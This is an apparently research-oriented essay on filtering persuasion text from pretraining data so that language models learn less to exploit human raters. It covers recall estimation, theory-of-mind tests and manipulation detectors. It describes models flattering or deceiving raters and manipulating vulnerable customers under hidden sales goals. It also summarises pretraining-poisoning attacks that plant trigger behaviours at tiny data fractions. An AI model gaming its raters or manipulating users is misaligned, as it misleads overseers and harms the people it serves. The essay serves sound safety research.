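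The definition should also fit what the study measures. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics of the exams they used to test their models, so it excluded psychiatry, public health and childcare. O'Brien and colleagues also used an existing test to define their target. No such test exists for rater exploitation, so researchers should take their list of techniques, such as inventing authorities or expressing unwarranted certainty, from outputs that fooled raters in a pilot study.

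Labellers should mark passages as well as whole documents, because persuasion text may be only a small part of a document. In Rathi and Radford's corpus, 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but only 37% were more than a tenth medical. A filter that classifies whole documents could easily miss a sales pitch in the comments under an ordinary article. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes the same weakness in common quality filters, which can miss text that outsiders inserted into ordinary web pages.

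### Whether labellers agree

Several people should label the same documents, so that researchers can measure agreement with a statistic that allows for chance, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. The basic idea of both is

(*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*),

where *A* is the share of cases on which labellers agree and *C* is the share expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw percentages are misleading when targets are rare. Two people who each label a random 2% of documents as persuasion will agree on 96% of all documents, but their kappa will be 0.

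Annotators have agreed fairly well when labelling specific techniques. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) defined 22 propaganda techniques, and its three annotators had alphas of 0.83, 0.91 and 0.56 when compared with the consolidated labels. Those labels presumably drew on the annotators' judgements, so agreement between the annotators was probably lower. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) used 18 techniques, which took so long to learn that the researchers considered the task unsuitable for crowdsourcing. Two small teams labelled 451 articles, then discussed their disagreements with a consolidator, which raised agreement on a related measure to as much as 0.76. Agreement before discussion is a better guide to how clear the definitions are.

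Who does the labelling can matter as much as the guidelines. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), groups of labellers looked for arguments with an unstated premise. Their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 under the same guidelines, depending mainly on who was in the group. In *ARGUS* (2026), labellers judged whether argumentative comments told a story, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.40. When the researchers split the labellers into two groups by how well they agreed, kappa rose to 0.50 in one and 0.61 in the other. They conclude that the groups had stable differences in perspective, though some of the rise is automatic because they grouped people who already agreed. If labellers of persuasion also held two consistent views, researchers should estimate recall under each view rather than average them.

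Unclear cases may be easier to compare with each other than to label yes or no. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) reports human judgments of the relative difference in persuasive language between two short texts, for 2,697 pairs. Researchers could rank passages this way, then choose a cut-off.

### Estimating recall

Suppose a corpus has 100 million documents and the classifier flags 2 million. Labellers read a sample of these and find that 80% are targets, so the filter removes about 1.6 million targets. They then read 10,000 random documents from the 98 million that the classifier did not flag, and find 40 targets. The estimated number of missed targets is

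98,000,000 × 40 / 10,000 = 392,000,

and recall is 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.392), or about 80%.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only 40 documents. Another sample of the same size might have contained anywhere from 28 to 52 targets, so recall could be roughly 76–86%. The uncertainty in precision matters much less. If the 80% precision figure came from 1,000 documents, its 2.5-point margin of error would change recall by only about half a point.

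Researchers can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily where they expect to find misses. Suppose 3 million of the unflagged documents scored just below the classifier's threshold and 10% of these are targets, compared with 0.1% of the other 95 million. Reading 2,500 documents from the first group and 7,500 from the second would narrow the range to about 77–83%. A purely random sample would need about 25,000 documents to reach the same precision.

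When persuasion text is this rare, even a low rate of labelling errors can greatly distort the recall estimate. If labellers wrongly mark one harmless document in 500 as persuasion, about 20 of the 40 apparent misses will be mistakes and the true recall will be 89%. A second person should recheck every apparent miss, mixed with documents that the first person labelled harmless, without knowing which are which.

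Recall can also differ greatly between kinds of text. A filter might remove nearly all sales manuals but only half of the flattery in fiction. Forty missed documents are too few to estimate recall for each kind separately, so a study focused on one technique needs a larger sample.

### Planted documents and a second classifier

Researchers can also plant documents that should be removed in the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter catches. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they had a language model rewrite biology papers as lectures, exams and articles, and used some of these to test their filters. For persuasion, writers could turn one sales technique into an advertisement, a scene from a novel and a forum reply. If the filter caught 95% of the advertisements but 40% of the scenes, its developers would know what to improve. This method covers only the kinds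 of text that researchers thought of. If the filter catches 95% of all planted documents but its recall estimated from sampling is 80%, the planted ones are probably too easy to detect.

Researchers can also compare the filter with a second, independent classifier. Suppose the classifier finds 1.2 million real targets, and the filter had already flagged 1.08 million of them, or 90%. If the two made their mistakes independently, the filter's recall on all targets would also be about 90%. The random sample gave only 80%, most likely because both miss the same subtle text.

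The second classifier should therefore use different training data and, if possible, a different method. Chen and colleagues tried a method that would be suitable. It compares a language model specialised in the target text with an ordinary one, and flags any document that the specialised model predicts much better.

Classifiers can also disagree because they have learned different definitions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, compared several toxicity classifiers on web pages and found that one flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another did. So when a second classifier flags a document that the filter kept, labellers must read it before counting it as a miss. Researchers also can't expect ordinary data cleaning to catch what the filter missed. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested a common type of quality filter that removed 45% of all sentences but kept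 69.3% of those that other methods had flagged as harmful.

### Why a good classifier score can mislead

The usual summary of a classifier's performance is its F1 score, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The score depends heavily on the share of test documents that are targets. A classifier that catches 95% of targets and wrongly flags 4% of other documents scores 0.95 when half the test documents are targets. Its score falls to 0.49 when only 2% are targets, because most of the documents it flags are then harmless.

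Test documents may also differ from the corpus, which may be why Chen and colleagues' best classifier failed as the second stage of their filter despite its F1 score of 0.96. It was tested on answers that Claude had written to exam questions, and had to pick out the answers to weapons questions from answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions. These were probably easier to tell apart than real web pages. The researchers also suspect that a written prompt defined harm less well than training on labelled examples. If the two-stage filter removed only documents that both stages flagged, the second stage could have lowered recall but not raised it. The researchers read samples of flagged documents and found them correctly flagged, but this checks precision, not recall.

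Recall can look high because of how researchers chose the test documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that their keyword list caught 98.02% of targets in a set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, with a precision of 58%. When they added web documents, precision fell to 44% but recall rose slightly, to 98.21%. Recall rose only because they had added just web documents that the list had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The test therefore can't measure how many relevant web pages contain too few of the listed terms to be flagged. Persuasion has much less specialized vocabulary, so such pages could make up most of the target text.

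Scores for different tasks are not comparable either. Rathi and Radford's document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.941) than their token classifier (0.894), yet token filtering worked better. But when they set several token classifiers to flag exactly 20% of tokens, the more accurate ones made better filters. So classifier scores are useful for choosing between similar filters, provided the test documents come from the corpus itself. They can't replace testing whether the filtered model has become worse at persuasion.

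### Noisy labels and lower thresholds

Rathi and Radford tested how much labelling errors matter by randomly flipping some of the labels from their best token classifier. The classifier already disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, and flipping a tenth of its labels would raise the disagreement to about 19%. Even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high.

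Labels for persuasion will probably contain more errors than labels for medicine, and the errors won't be random. A classifier that missed all flattery in dialogue would leave in everything the model needed to learn flattery. The same number of misses spread across many techniques might do less damage.

One remedy is to lower the classifier's threshold. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could make an effective filter if they set it to remove nearly all the target text and trained large enough models on the rest. In the example of 100 million documents, a lower threshold might flag 5 million instead of 2 million and raise recall from 80% to 90%. The filter would discard 3 million more documents to catch about 200,000 more targets, which would increase the risk of damaging useful abilities.

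Coarse labels harmed token classifiers much less than wrong labels did. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on labels for each token, so people who label persuasion could mark a passage as flattering without deciding which words make it so.

### How much the remaining text matters

In the same example, the 392,000 missed documents make up 0.4% of those the filter kept. Much smaller amounts of text can affect a model if they are designed to. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. Three of four attacks still had a measurable effect after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. One made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, another made it repeat its prompt after a trigger phrase,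 and the third made it prefer a certain product or a false fact. The gibberish attack worked even when 0.001% of the data was planted.

Deliberate poisoning is an imperfect guide to the effects of persuasion text that a filter misses. The attack on product preferences and facts is the most relevant, because it needed no trigger and so affected every user. But it used 100 million tokens to teach at most 100 simple comparisons, and the examples were all consistent with one another and written as conversations with an assistant. Missed persuasion text covers many subjects and techniques and rarely involves an AI assistant, so a model probably learns less from each word of it. The fourth attack tried to make models comply with harmful requests and failed, apparently because they couldn't learn such a complex behaviour from so few examples. Skilled persuasion may be closer in complexity to that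 behaviour than to producing gibberish.

The study could also understate the danger. Its later training did not reward the planted behaviour, but RLHF can reward flattery, so it may strengthen even a weak initial tendency to flatter.

Rathi and Radford left all the medical text in for the first 40% of training and filtered only after that, which made the filter about ten times less effective. This suggests that a filter that misses 40% of its targets could lose most of its benefit, although text from early in training may have a different effect from text scattered throughout.

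A persuasion study could measure the effect of the missed text by putting some of the removed text back. In the example, returning a quarter of the removed targets would roughly double the amount the model is trained on. If the model then became noticeably more persuasive, the missed documents probably matter too, but if it remained much less persuasive than the unfiltered model, they probably matter little. The test would be uninformative if the filtered model were already as persuasive as the unfiltered one, because the missed text alone might be enough to make it so.

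Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless behaviours in large training runs at known rates. Researchers could adapt this idea by inventing three sales techniques and describing one in 10 documents, one in 100 and one in 1,000. Asking the finished model about each technique would show roughly how many descriptions it needs to learn one, but not how many examples it needs before it uses one unprompted.

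### Tracing behaviour back to documents

All these methods assume that models learn persuasion from text that people recognise as persuasion. Rathi and Radford point out that researchers want to remove text that improves an ability, and that a label based on knowledge is only a stand-in for this. Some text may improve an ability without looking related to it. Rathi and Radford suggest selecting documents by their influence instead, as do Chen and colleagues.

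Influence functions estimate how a model's loss on a particular answer would change if one training document had slightly more weight. (A lower loss means that the model finds the answer more likely.) The standard estimate is

−*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*d*,

where *g* is the gradient of the loss on the answer, meaning the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that loss fastest, *d* is the same for the document, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. A strongly negative result means that training on the document made the answer more likely. *H* is far too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers use approximations.

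Researchers could check a persuasion filter by collecting wrong answers that fooled raters and pairing each with an honest answer to the same question. They would then rank documents by how much each one made the misleading answer more likely relative to the honest one. Without the pairing, a wrong answer with an invented statistic about British trade would mostly lead them to documents about British trade. If the filter had kept most of the top-ranked documents, and these were forum arguments or news reports, the definition of persuasion text would be too narrow.

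The estimates are less reliable for designing a filter than for checking one. They apply to small changes in the weight of a single document, and removing 2 million documents at once could have a different effect, because the model may learn the same thing from other documents. Computing a gradient for every document takes about as much compute as training on the whole corpus again, so researchers would probably have to work with a sample. They should also select documents using different tasks from those in the final test, or the filter might reduce exploitation only on the questions used to build it. A filter based entirely on influence could also remove a lot of text that nobody would call persuasion. Developers might want to use such a filter if it made models exploit raters less, but that result would not show that persuasion knowledge had caused the exploitation.

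## Which useful abilities might the filter damage?

A filter that catches nearly all persuasion text will also remove a lot of text that models learn useful skills from. The abilities most at risk are working out what other people believe and want, writing fiction and dialogue, and arguing honestly for a position. Existing filters have done little damage to abilities they didn't target, but the material they targeted was easier to separate from other text. Standard benchmarks would also show little of this kind of damage.

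### Why persuasion is harder to cut out than weapons knowledge

Few people need to know how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a model without this knowledge is about as useful to most people as before. But ordinary work draws on the same knowledge as persuasion. Teachers have to find out what a pupil has misunderstood and then change the pupil's mind. Negotiators need to know what the other side wants, and lawyers have to anticipate a judge's doubts. A counsellor may help a client question a harmful belief.

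These abilities all rely on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. Swindling relies on it too, because deceiving people involves planning for them to hold a false belief (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). *AI Deception* lists theory of mind among the abilities that let a model deceive, but adds that it also supports prediction and coordination.

Damage to one social skill may spread to others. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models on theory of mind and on pragmatic reasoning, the ability to understand what a speaker implies ("It's cold in here" may be a request to close the window). Scores on the two correlated at 0.68. In 20 of the models, the researchers then switched off up to 1% of the internal units, targeting those that distinguished stories about people's beliefs and intentions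 from similar stories without them. Scores fell on both kinds of task, by slightly more than when the researchers switched off the same number of unresponsive units. The models also got worse at keeping track of objects in a story. The result suggests that these skills rely on some of the same units, although switching off parts of a finished model is not the same as training it on less text.

### Persuasion without theory of mind

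A model may not need much theory of mind to persuade people. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used a game in which a persuader wants another player to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The other player lacks some facts about the proposals. Learning two particular facts will persuade them, but learning all the facts will make them prefer a different proposal. In one version of the game, the persuader can see what the other player knows and values, while in the other the persuader has to find out by asking.

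| Player to be persuaded | o3, has to ask | Humans, have to ask | o3, can see | Humans, can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to relevant facts | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had to ask for information, it did no better against the program than someone revealing facts at random. It revealed 5.3 facts per game, while human persuaders revealed 2.5. Yet it persuaded people at least as often as human persuaders did. Real people volunteered information, and they seemed to tolerate being shown so many facts, or even to find it convincing. Some of these figures are imprecise (the 94% comes from 18 games), and o3's failure against the program may reflect poor planning rather than poor theory of mind.

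A filter could therefore damage theory of mind without reducing exploitation, because the model could still persuade raters with many plausible claims. But theory of mind does give a persuader some advantage. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models with 3 billion parameters to change another model's views. Some versions also listed likely objections and received a prediction of how far the audience agreed with each. Reinforcement learning alone increased the average shift in agreement by 2.8 points on a 100-point scale for one model and 9.4 for the other. The objections and predictions added another 2.9 and 2.6 points, about as much as reinforcement learning for the first model and far less for the second.

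### Tests of theory of mind

The classic false-belief test comes from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. A model can pass by applying the rule that people look where they last saw something, or because its training data contained many versions of the story. The second shortcut could distort a filtering study, because a filter that removes psychology papers may also remove copies of the test. The filtered model could then do worse only because the story is less familiar.

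New tests avoid this problem. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) give two copies of a model the same four words and a profession each. The copies must choose the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "oven", "anchor", "salt" and "time". If each knows the other's profession, both should choose "salt", which relates to both jobs. If only the baker knows the other's profession, both should choose "anchor". If neither knows, the best choice is "time", which relates to neither job.

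Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in nearly every game of the first two kinds, but struggled with the third unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models were right in only about 20–30% of games when one player knew more than the other. The majority were open models with between 1 and 31 billion parameters, the size at which researchers could afford to test a filter. Models of that size might do badly on this test with or without the filter, so a low score alone would not show that the filter had damaged this ability.

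In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) adapted the classic test so that models had to create a belief instead of inferring one, for example by sending Sally out of the room before moving the marble. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only one of six models to beat human participants. However, changing the setting, such as from a hospital to a wedding, affected GPT-5 more than it affected people.

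This test is particularly useful because some tasks involve creating true beliefs, as a teacher does, and others involve creating false ones. Ideally, a filter would lower scores only on the false-belief tasks. But those tasks are harder for people and models anyway. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on them were about a sixth of its odds on the true-belief tasks. A lower score on false beliefs would suggest that the filter had worked as intended only if the control model, trained without similar but harmless text, did not show the same drop.

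*TactfulToM* (2025) tests whether models understand white lies, a harmless use of the kind of knowledge that a persuasion filter targets. General reading tests are a poor substitute for theory-of-mind tests, because Aoshima (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, found that a series of open models had improved at reading comprehension without comparable gains in theory of mind. Researchers should let either all or none of the models reason before answering, since *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) links reasoning to more robust results.

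### Fiction and other writing

Characters in fiction often flatter, deceive and persuade one another, so a broad persuasion filter would remove a lot of fiction. The closest experiments add or leave out whole collections of books. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) compared two versions of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. They found that fiction mainly affected how the model produced characters, meaning plausible people who do not exist. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models trained to handle long texts predicted text less well when their training data lacked Books3, a large collection of published books.

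Standard benchmarks can miss this kind of loss. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), adding fiction to a Norwegian model's training data lowered its average score by 1.4%, while adding newspapers and non-fiction books raised it by 6.5%. But fiction also made the model's writing more varied. A filter that removed fiction might raise a model's benchmark scores while making its writing less varied.

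Long stories are probably a poor test of the damage, because the unfiltered model may not write them well either. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) points out that models still struggle to write compelling long fiction despite having so much of it in their training data. Short scenes, letters and explanations are better tests, and people should compare them without knowing which model wrote each one.

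These readers are also raters, so they may prefer the unfiltered model's writing because of the tricks the filter is meant to remove. Experienced editors with plenty of time could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether two characters sound different from each other or whether a character's motives make sense. For arguments, someone should check the facts before anyone judges the style. For teaching, a more objective test is whether learners can solve new problems afterwards.

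### Losses at the edge of existing filters

Filters tend to do the most damage to subjects close to their target. When Rathi and Radford filtered out medical tokens, their largest models did slightly worse on biology questions but no worse on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects. That is a small loss, but fairly few subjects are closely related to medicine, while persuasion is closely related to most writing about people. More aggressive filtering also lowered their smaller models' performance across subjects. A persuasion filter might need to be aggressive because persuasion is so hard to recognise.

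Filters also remove text that nobody meant to target. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how often harm filters removed sentences that named particular people. One list of banned words, whose most frequent matches included "sex" and "nude", removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women but 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Another list's most frequent matches included "married to". A persuasion filter could similarly remove more sermons than lectures, or more beauty advice than car reviews. Its developers should check what share of the text it removes for each subject, dialect and group of people mentioned.

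Reading the removed text will not reveal all the damage, so researchers have to train the filtered model and test it. *Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* compared 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, trained on differently selected data, and found that the characteristics of the text did not predict the effects of filtering.

### Measuring the cost fairly

A model whose training data had the same amount of text removed at random is a better baseline here than the main experiment's control. That control was trained without harmless text similar to what the filter removes, including dialogue and fiction, so it may have lost some social skill too. Comparing the filtered model only with that control would then understate the filter's damage to useful abilities. All the models should still train on the same number of tokens, as in the main experiment.

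Suppose these are the scores on a test of social reasoning:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70% |
| Random text removed | 70% |
| Similar harmless text removed | 67% |
| Persuasion text removed | 65% |

The filter lowers the model's score on useful abilities by 5 points. Three of those points come from losing dialogue and fiction in general, and only 2 come from losing the persuasion text in particular. A developer deciding whether to use the filter should consider the full 5-point drop.

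Researchers often report that a filter caused "no significant drop", but this can simply mean that the test was too small. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 70% on 500 questions and the filtered model 67% on another 500. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.67 × 0.33 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points,

so the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about −2.7 to 8.7 points. The drop is not significant, yet the filter may have cost almost 9 points.

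An equivalence test requires evidence that the models are equally good, rather than assuming it. Before seeing the results, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They conclude that the models are equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin on both sides, which amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. If only a loss would matter, they can use a non-inferiority test, which checks only that the loss is smaller than the margin.

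With a margin of 3 points, scores of around 70% and no real difference between the models, a non-inferiority test with 80% power needs

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

questions per model. Giving both models the same questions reduces this number considerably. If exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of the questions, 0.15 replaces 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 in the formula and about 1,030 questions are enough. More questions do not remove the element of chance in pretraining, so the result still applies to these particular models more than to the filter in general.

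The margin depends on what the model is for. Tice and colleagues described the loss of capability from their training changes as minimal, with average scores on seven general benchmarks falling by at most 4 points. A 4-point loss would fail a test with a 3-point margin. Researchers should also set a separate margin for each important ability, because averaging counselling scores with chemistry and arithmetic scores could hide a large loss in counselling.

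Two models can also pass an equivalence test because both are guessing or because both answer almost everything correctly. An easy check is to test a version of the unfiltered model saved halfway through pretraining. If it scores the same as the finished model, the test probably can't detect moderate damage, so a good result for the filtered model is only weak evidence that the filter did no harm.

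### Narrower filters

One way to limit the damage is to remove only texts that teach manipulation, such as sales courses, seduction guides and instructions for fraud, and keep fiction, court reports and ordinary arguments. But the remaining texts would contain many examples of persuasion, so the filter might only keep the model from learning techniques that are hard to pick up from those examples.

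Researchers could compare a series of filters, each broader than the last. The first might remove only manuals, the second might also remove manipulative advertising, and the third might remove persuasive scenes in fiction as well. If the second filter reduced exploitation as much as the third, there would be no reason to remove the fiction. Each filter requires its own pretraining run, so it makes sense to start with the broadest. If even that one has no effect on exploitation, the narrower ones are unlikely to help.

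Another compromise is the gentler version of token filtering, which keeps the target tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. A swindler's speech in a novel would stay in the text without the model being trained to write it. The model would still learn to predict the victim's reply and what happens next, which might preserve much of its understanding of people and perhaps its ability to spot manipulation. But it may also learn which tactics work on people, and feedback training could then teach it to use that knowledge.

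### Restoring abilities later

A developer could also filter broadly during pretraining and then restore the lost abilities with carefully chosen text. Some evidence suggests this can work. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (2024) reports that fine-tuning on artificial stories about who knows what raised accuracy on ToMi, an older test, by 27 points. But ToMi's stories and questions are similar to the fine-tuning data, so the gain may not extend to conversations with real people. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) adds to this doubt, reporting that reinforcement learning did not give small models a theory of mind that generalised.

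The greater risk is that restoring the ability also restores the model's tendency to exploit raters. Tice and colleagues' good examples worked nearly as well when added only late in training, and text about human motives added late might be just as effective at undoing a persuasion filter. Han, Liu and You found that their base model could not use information about its audience well until it was trained with reinforcement learning. RLHF might similarly train a model to use its restored social skills to exploit its raters.

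Developers may be able to restore these abilities more safely by training on text from tutoring sessions, cooperative games and honest negotiations, which all require a model to work out what someone else knows but rarely reward it for creating a false belief. If developers restore the abilities before RLHF, the model can learn to exploit raters with them. Restoring them afterwards avoids this at first, but the risk returns with the next round of feedback training.

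Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train sensitive material back into a filtered model and offer that version only to trusted users. This suits weapons knowledge, where the danger is what a user does with it. But a model can learn to exploit its raters however trustworthy its eventual users are, so developers would also need to measure the restored version's false approval rate after RLHF. If its social reasoning recovered but its false approval rate stayed low, the useful ability and the exploit would be at least partly separable. If both rose, they probably depend on much of the same knowledge.

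## Would a filtered model be worse at spotting manipulation?

A model that has never read about manipulation may not recognise it. Suppose a user mentions a new boyfriend overseas who needs $900 for customs fees. A model that doesn't know how romance fraud works might help her arrange the transfer instead of warning her. It might also miss flattery or false urgency when reviewing another model's answers or its own drafts. Nobody seems to have published a model filtered for persuasion, so the closest evidence comes from filters for toxic language and for medicine, and that evidence conflicts.

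### What happened with toxic language

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) removed web documents that an automatic classifier scored as toxic and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the rest. Every model was then fine-tuned on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, so any remaining difference came from pretraining. The strictest filter cut a combined measure of toxic output by 52% and lowered the average score for identifying toxicity by 5%. Most of the loss came from hard cases. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on messages designed to fool classifiers, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on machine-written statements about minority groups. Manipulators also try to avoid notice, so a filtered model might still catch obvious manipulation but miss subtler attempts.

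The strictest filter discarded 39% of the corpus, but the loss of text probably doesn't explain the result. Filters for low-quality text improved detection even when they removed more than half of the corpus. The best detector was trained without the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added toxic text instead of removing it. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. Models trained with more 4chan text were better at identifying toxicity. Up to a point they also produced more of it, but it was easier to correct afterwards. The corrections included DPO and steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, in this case away from a direction associated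 with toxicity. The table shows the average toxicity of the output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for one set of prompts.

| Training data | No correction | DPO | Weak steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Strong steering did more damage to general language ability in the model trained on 4chan, so its advantage is smaller than the last column suggests. With weak steering, the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well, and the model trained on 4chan was still less than half as toxic. The DPO result is the most relevant here because DPO trains on preferences. With supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan text helped only slightly (37.6 against 39.3).

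Li and colleagues explain these results by how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions for those concepts overlap. They measured a concept's overlap as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and any other concept's, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means complete overlap. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature's overlap fell sharply as the feature became more common in the training data. Less overlap makes a concept easier to detect, and easier to suppress without disturbing others. It might also make a concept easier to strengthen. Li and colleagues only tried to reduce toxicity, but raters who like flattery would push a model towards it. A clear internal concept of flattery could then help the model learn to exploit those raters faster.

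Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tested how well safety training lasts through later fine-tuning. They scored pretraining text for harmfulness, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it, and taught all the models to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. Afterward, the model pretrained on everything complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the one pretrained only on the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding moderately harmful text, rewritten to explain its context and dangers, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses lowered it further to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

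The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is modest, and it concerns compliance more than recognition. But it fits the reversal Tice and colleagues saw, in which a model given bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one after safety training. The rewritten text also suggests that a persuasion filter should keep consumer advice and fraud warnings, although a good warning often describes the trick well enough for a reader to use it.

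### What happened with medicine

Rathi and Radford found much less damage. They trained probes on each model's internal activity to tell medical tokens from others. The probes did only slightly worse on filtered models than on unfiltered ones, and the gap was smaller for larger models.

They also trained their largest chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the model trained with medical tokens replaced by a blank marker refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it refused ordinary questions hardly more often. The gentler version of token filtering led to slightly fewer refusals than no filter. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions, which is a bad sign for filtering persuasion, where whole documents are easier to label than single words.

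Rathi and Radford think token filtering helped because it gives the model an easy cue. The model has never learned to predict "warfarin", so it can learn to refuse whenever a question contains unfamiliar words, without having learned what they mean. An insult offers no such cue, since the model has seen all its words in harmless contexts. Another of their tests supports this explanation. In models with 61 million parameters, token filtering made it much harder for probes to tell neurology from infectious disease, since both were simply unfamiliar to the models, but the probes could still tell either subject from non-medical text.

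### Which case manipulation resembles

Manipulation looks more like toxicity, because it mostly uses ordinary words. Some of the best evidence comes from *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, in which Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had them advise customers who mentioned a vulnerability or its opposite. In one example, an airline's assistant had to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. When the customer said money was very short, the assistant used this as a reason to take the voucher.

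The researchers then tested how well different detectors could find such replies. They scored each detector by its chance of ranking a random manipulative reply above a random harmless one, so 50% is guesswork. Word and word-pair counts scored 83–86% at finding manipulative sales pitches among all replies, but only 67–70% at separating them from ordinary sales pitches. A fine-tuned language model that also read the customer's message scored 91% on the second task. The researchers also replaced the customer's disclosure with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. This changed whether the reply counted as manipulative in 4,226 cases.

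A reviewer also has to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. These are two parts of the same subject, much as neurology and infectious disease are both parts of medicine. If a filter had removed both kinds of persuasion from the training data, fair and dishonest arguments might be equally unfamiliar to the model, and it might refuse to help with either.

Some manipulation does have its own vocabulary, such as the jargon of seduction manuals and pyramid schemes, and a filtered model might find it as conspicuous as "warfarin". Researchers can check this by comparing losses. If *F* and *U* are the losses of the filtered and unfiltered models, the useful quantity is

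(*F* − *U* on manipulative text) − (*F* − *U* on similar harmless text).

A large positive value means manipulative text is especially unfamiliar to the filtered model, which could then learn to react to it. If the value is near zero, the toxicity results are the better guide.

### A test of recognition

A direct test would have the filtered, unfiltered and control models judge the same conversations. Jiang and colleagues' replies would suit this test well because every message from a vulnerable customer has a matching one from a customer without the problem, so a model would gain nothing by reacting to any mention of money. Their manipulators are all AI models, so the test should also include human manipulators. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers 5,000 dialogues from real-world sources. *What People Choose Not to Say*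 (Bian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covers finer distinctions such as withholding, evasion and fabrication, though its benchmark is not limited to text.

Two other projects could supply longer conversations with models. *CogManip* (2026) has 1,000 scenarios covering 15 strategies. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) studied how 1,035 people's beliefs changed as they talked to models, some of which had hidden harmful aims. Its data could show whether a filtered model misses the attempts that work on people.

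The results must include false alarms, because a filter that made a model more suspicious in general would raise the model's catch rate without making it better at telling manipulative dialogues from others. On *MentalManip* (2024), an earlier dataset of dialogues, Llama 2 13B caught 99.7% of the manipulative ones, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Its accuracy was 72%, no better than if it had flagged every dialogue.

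Each model should judge every conversation twice, first with a plain question and then with a definition of the tactics added. Suppose the unfiltered model is right 75% of the time without the definition and 78% with it. If the filtered model goes from 66% to 77%, it mainly lacked the definition, which a developer can put in the prompt. If it reaches only 68%, the filter has removed something a definition can't replace. Guidance has a limited effect even on strong models. In *Enhanced Detection of Conversational Mental Manipulation Through Advanced Prompting Techniques* (2024), worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.9% to 77.8%, while reasoning without examples lowered it slightly.

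The models that researchers can afford to filter may be too weak for this version of the test. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were right 52–53% of the time when Jiang and colleagues simply asked them whether a sales pitch was manipulative, and two commercial models averaged only 62%.

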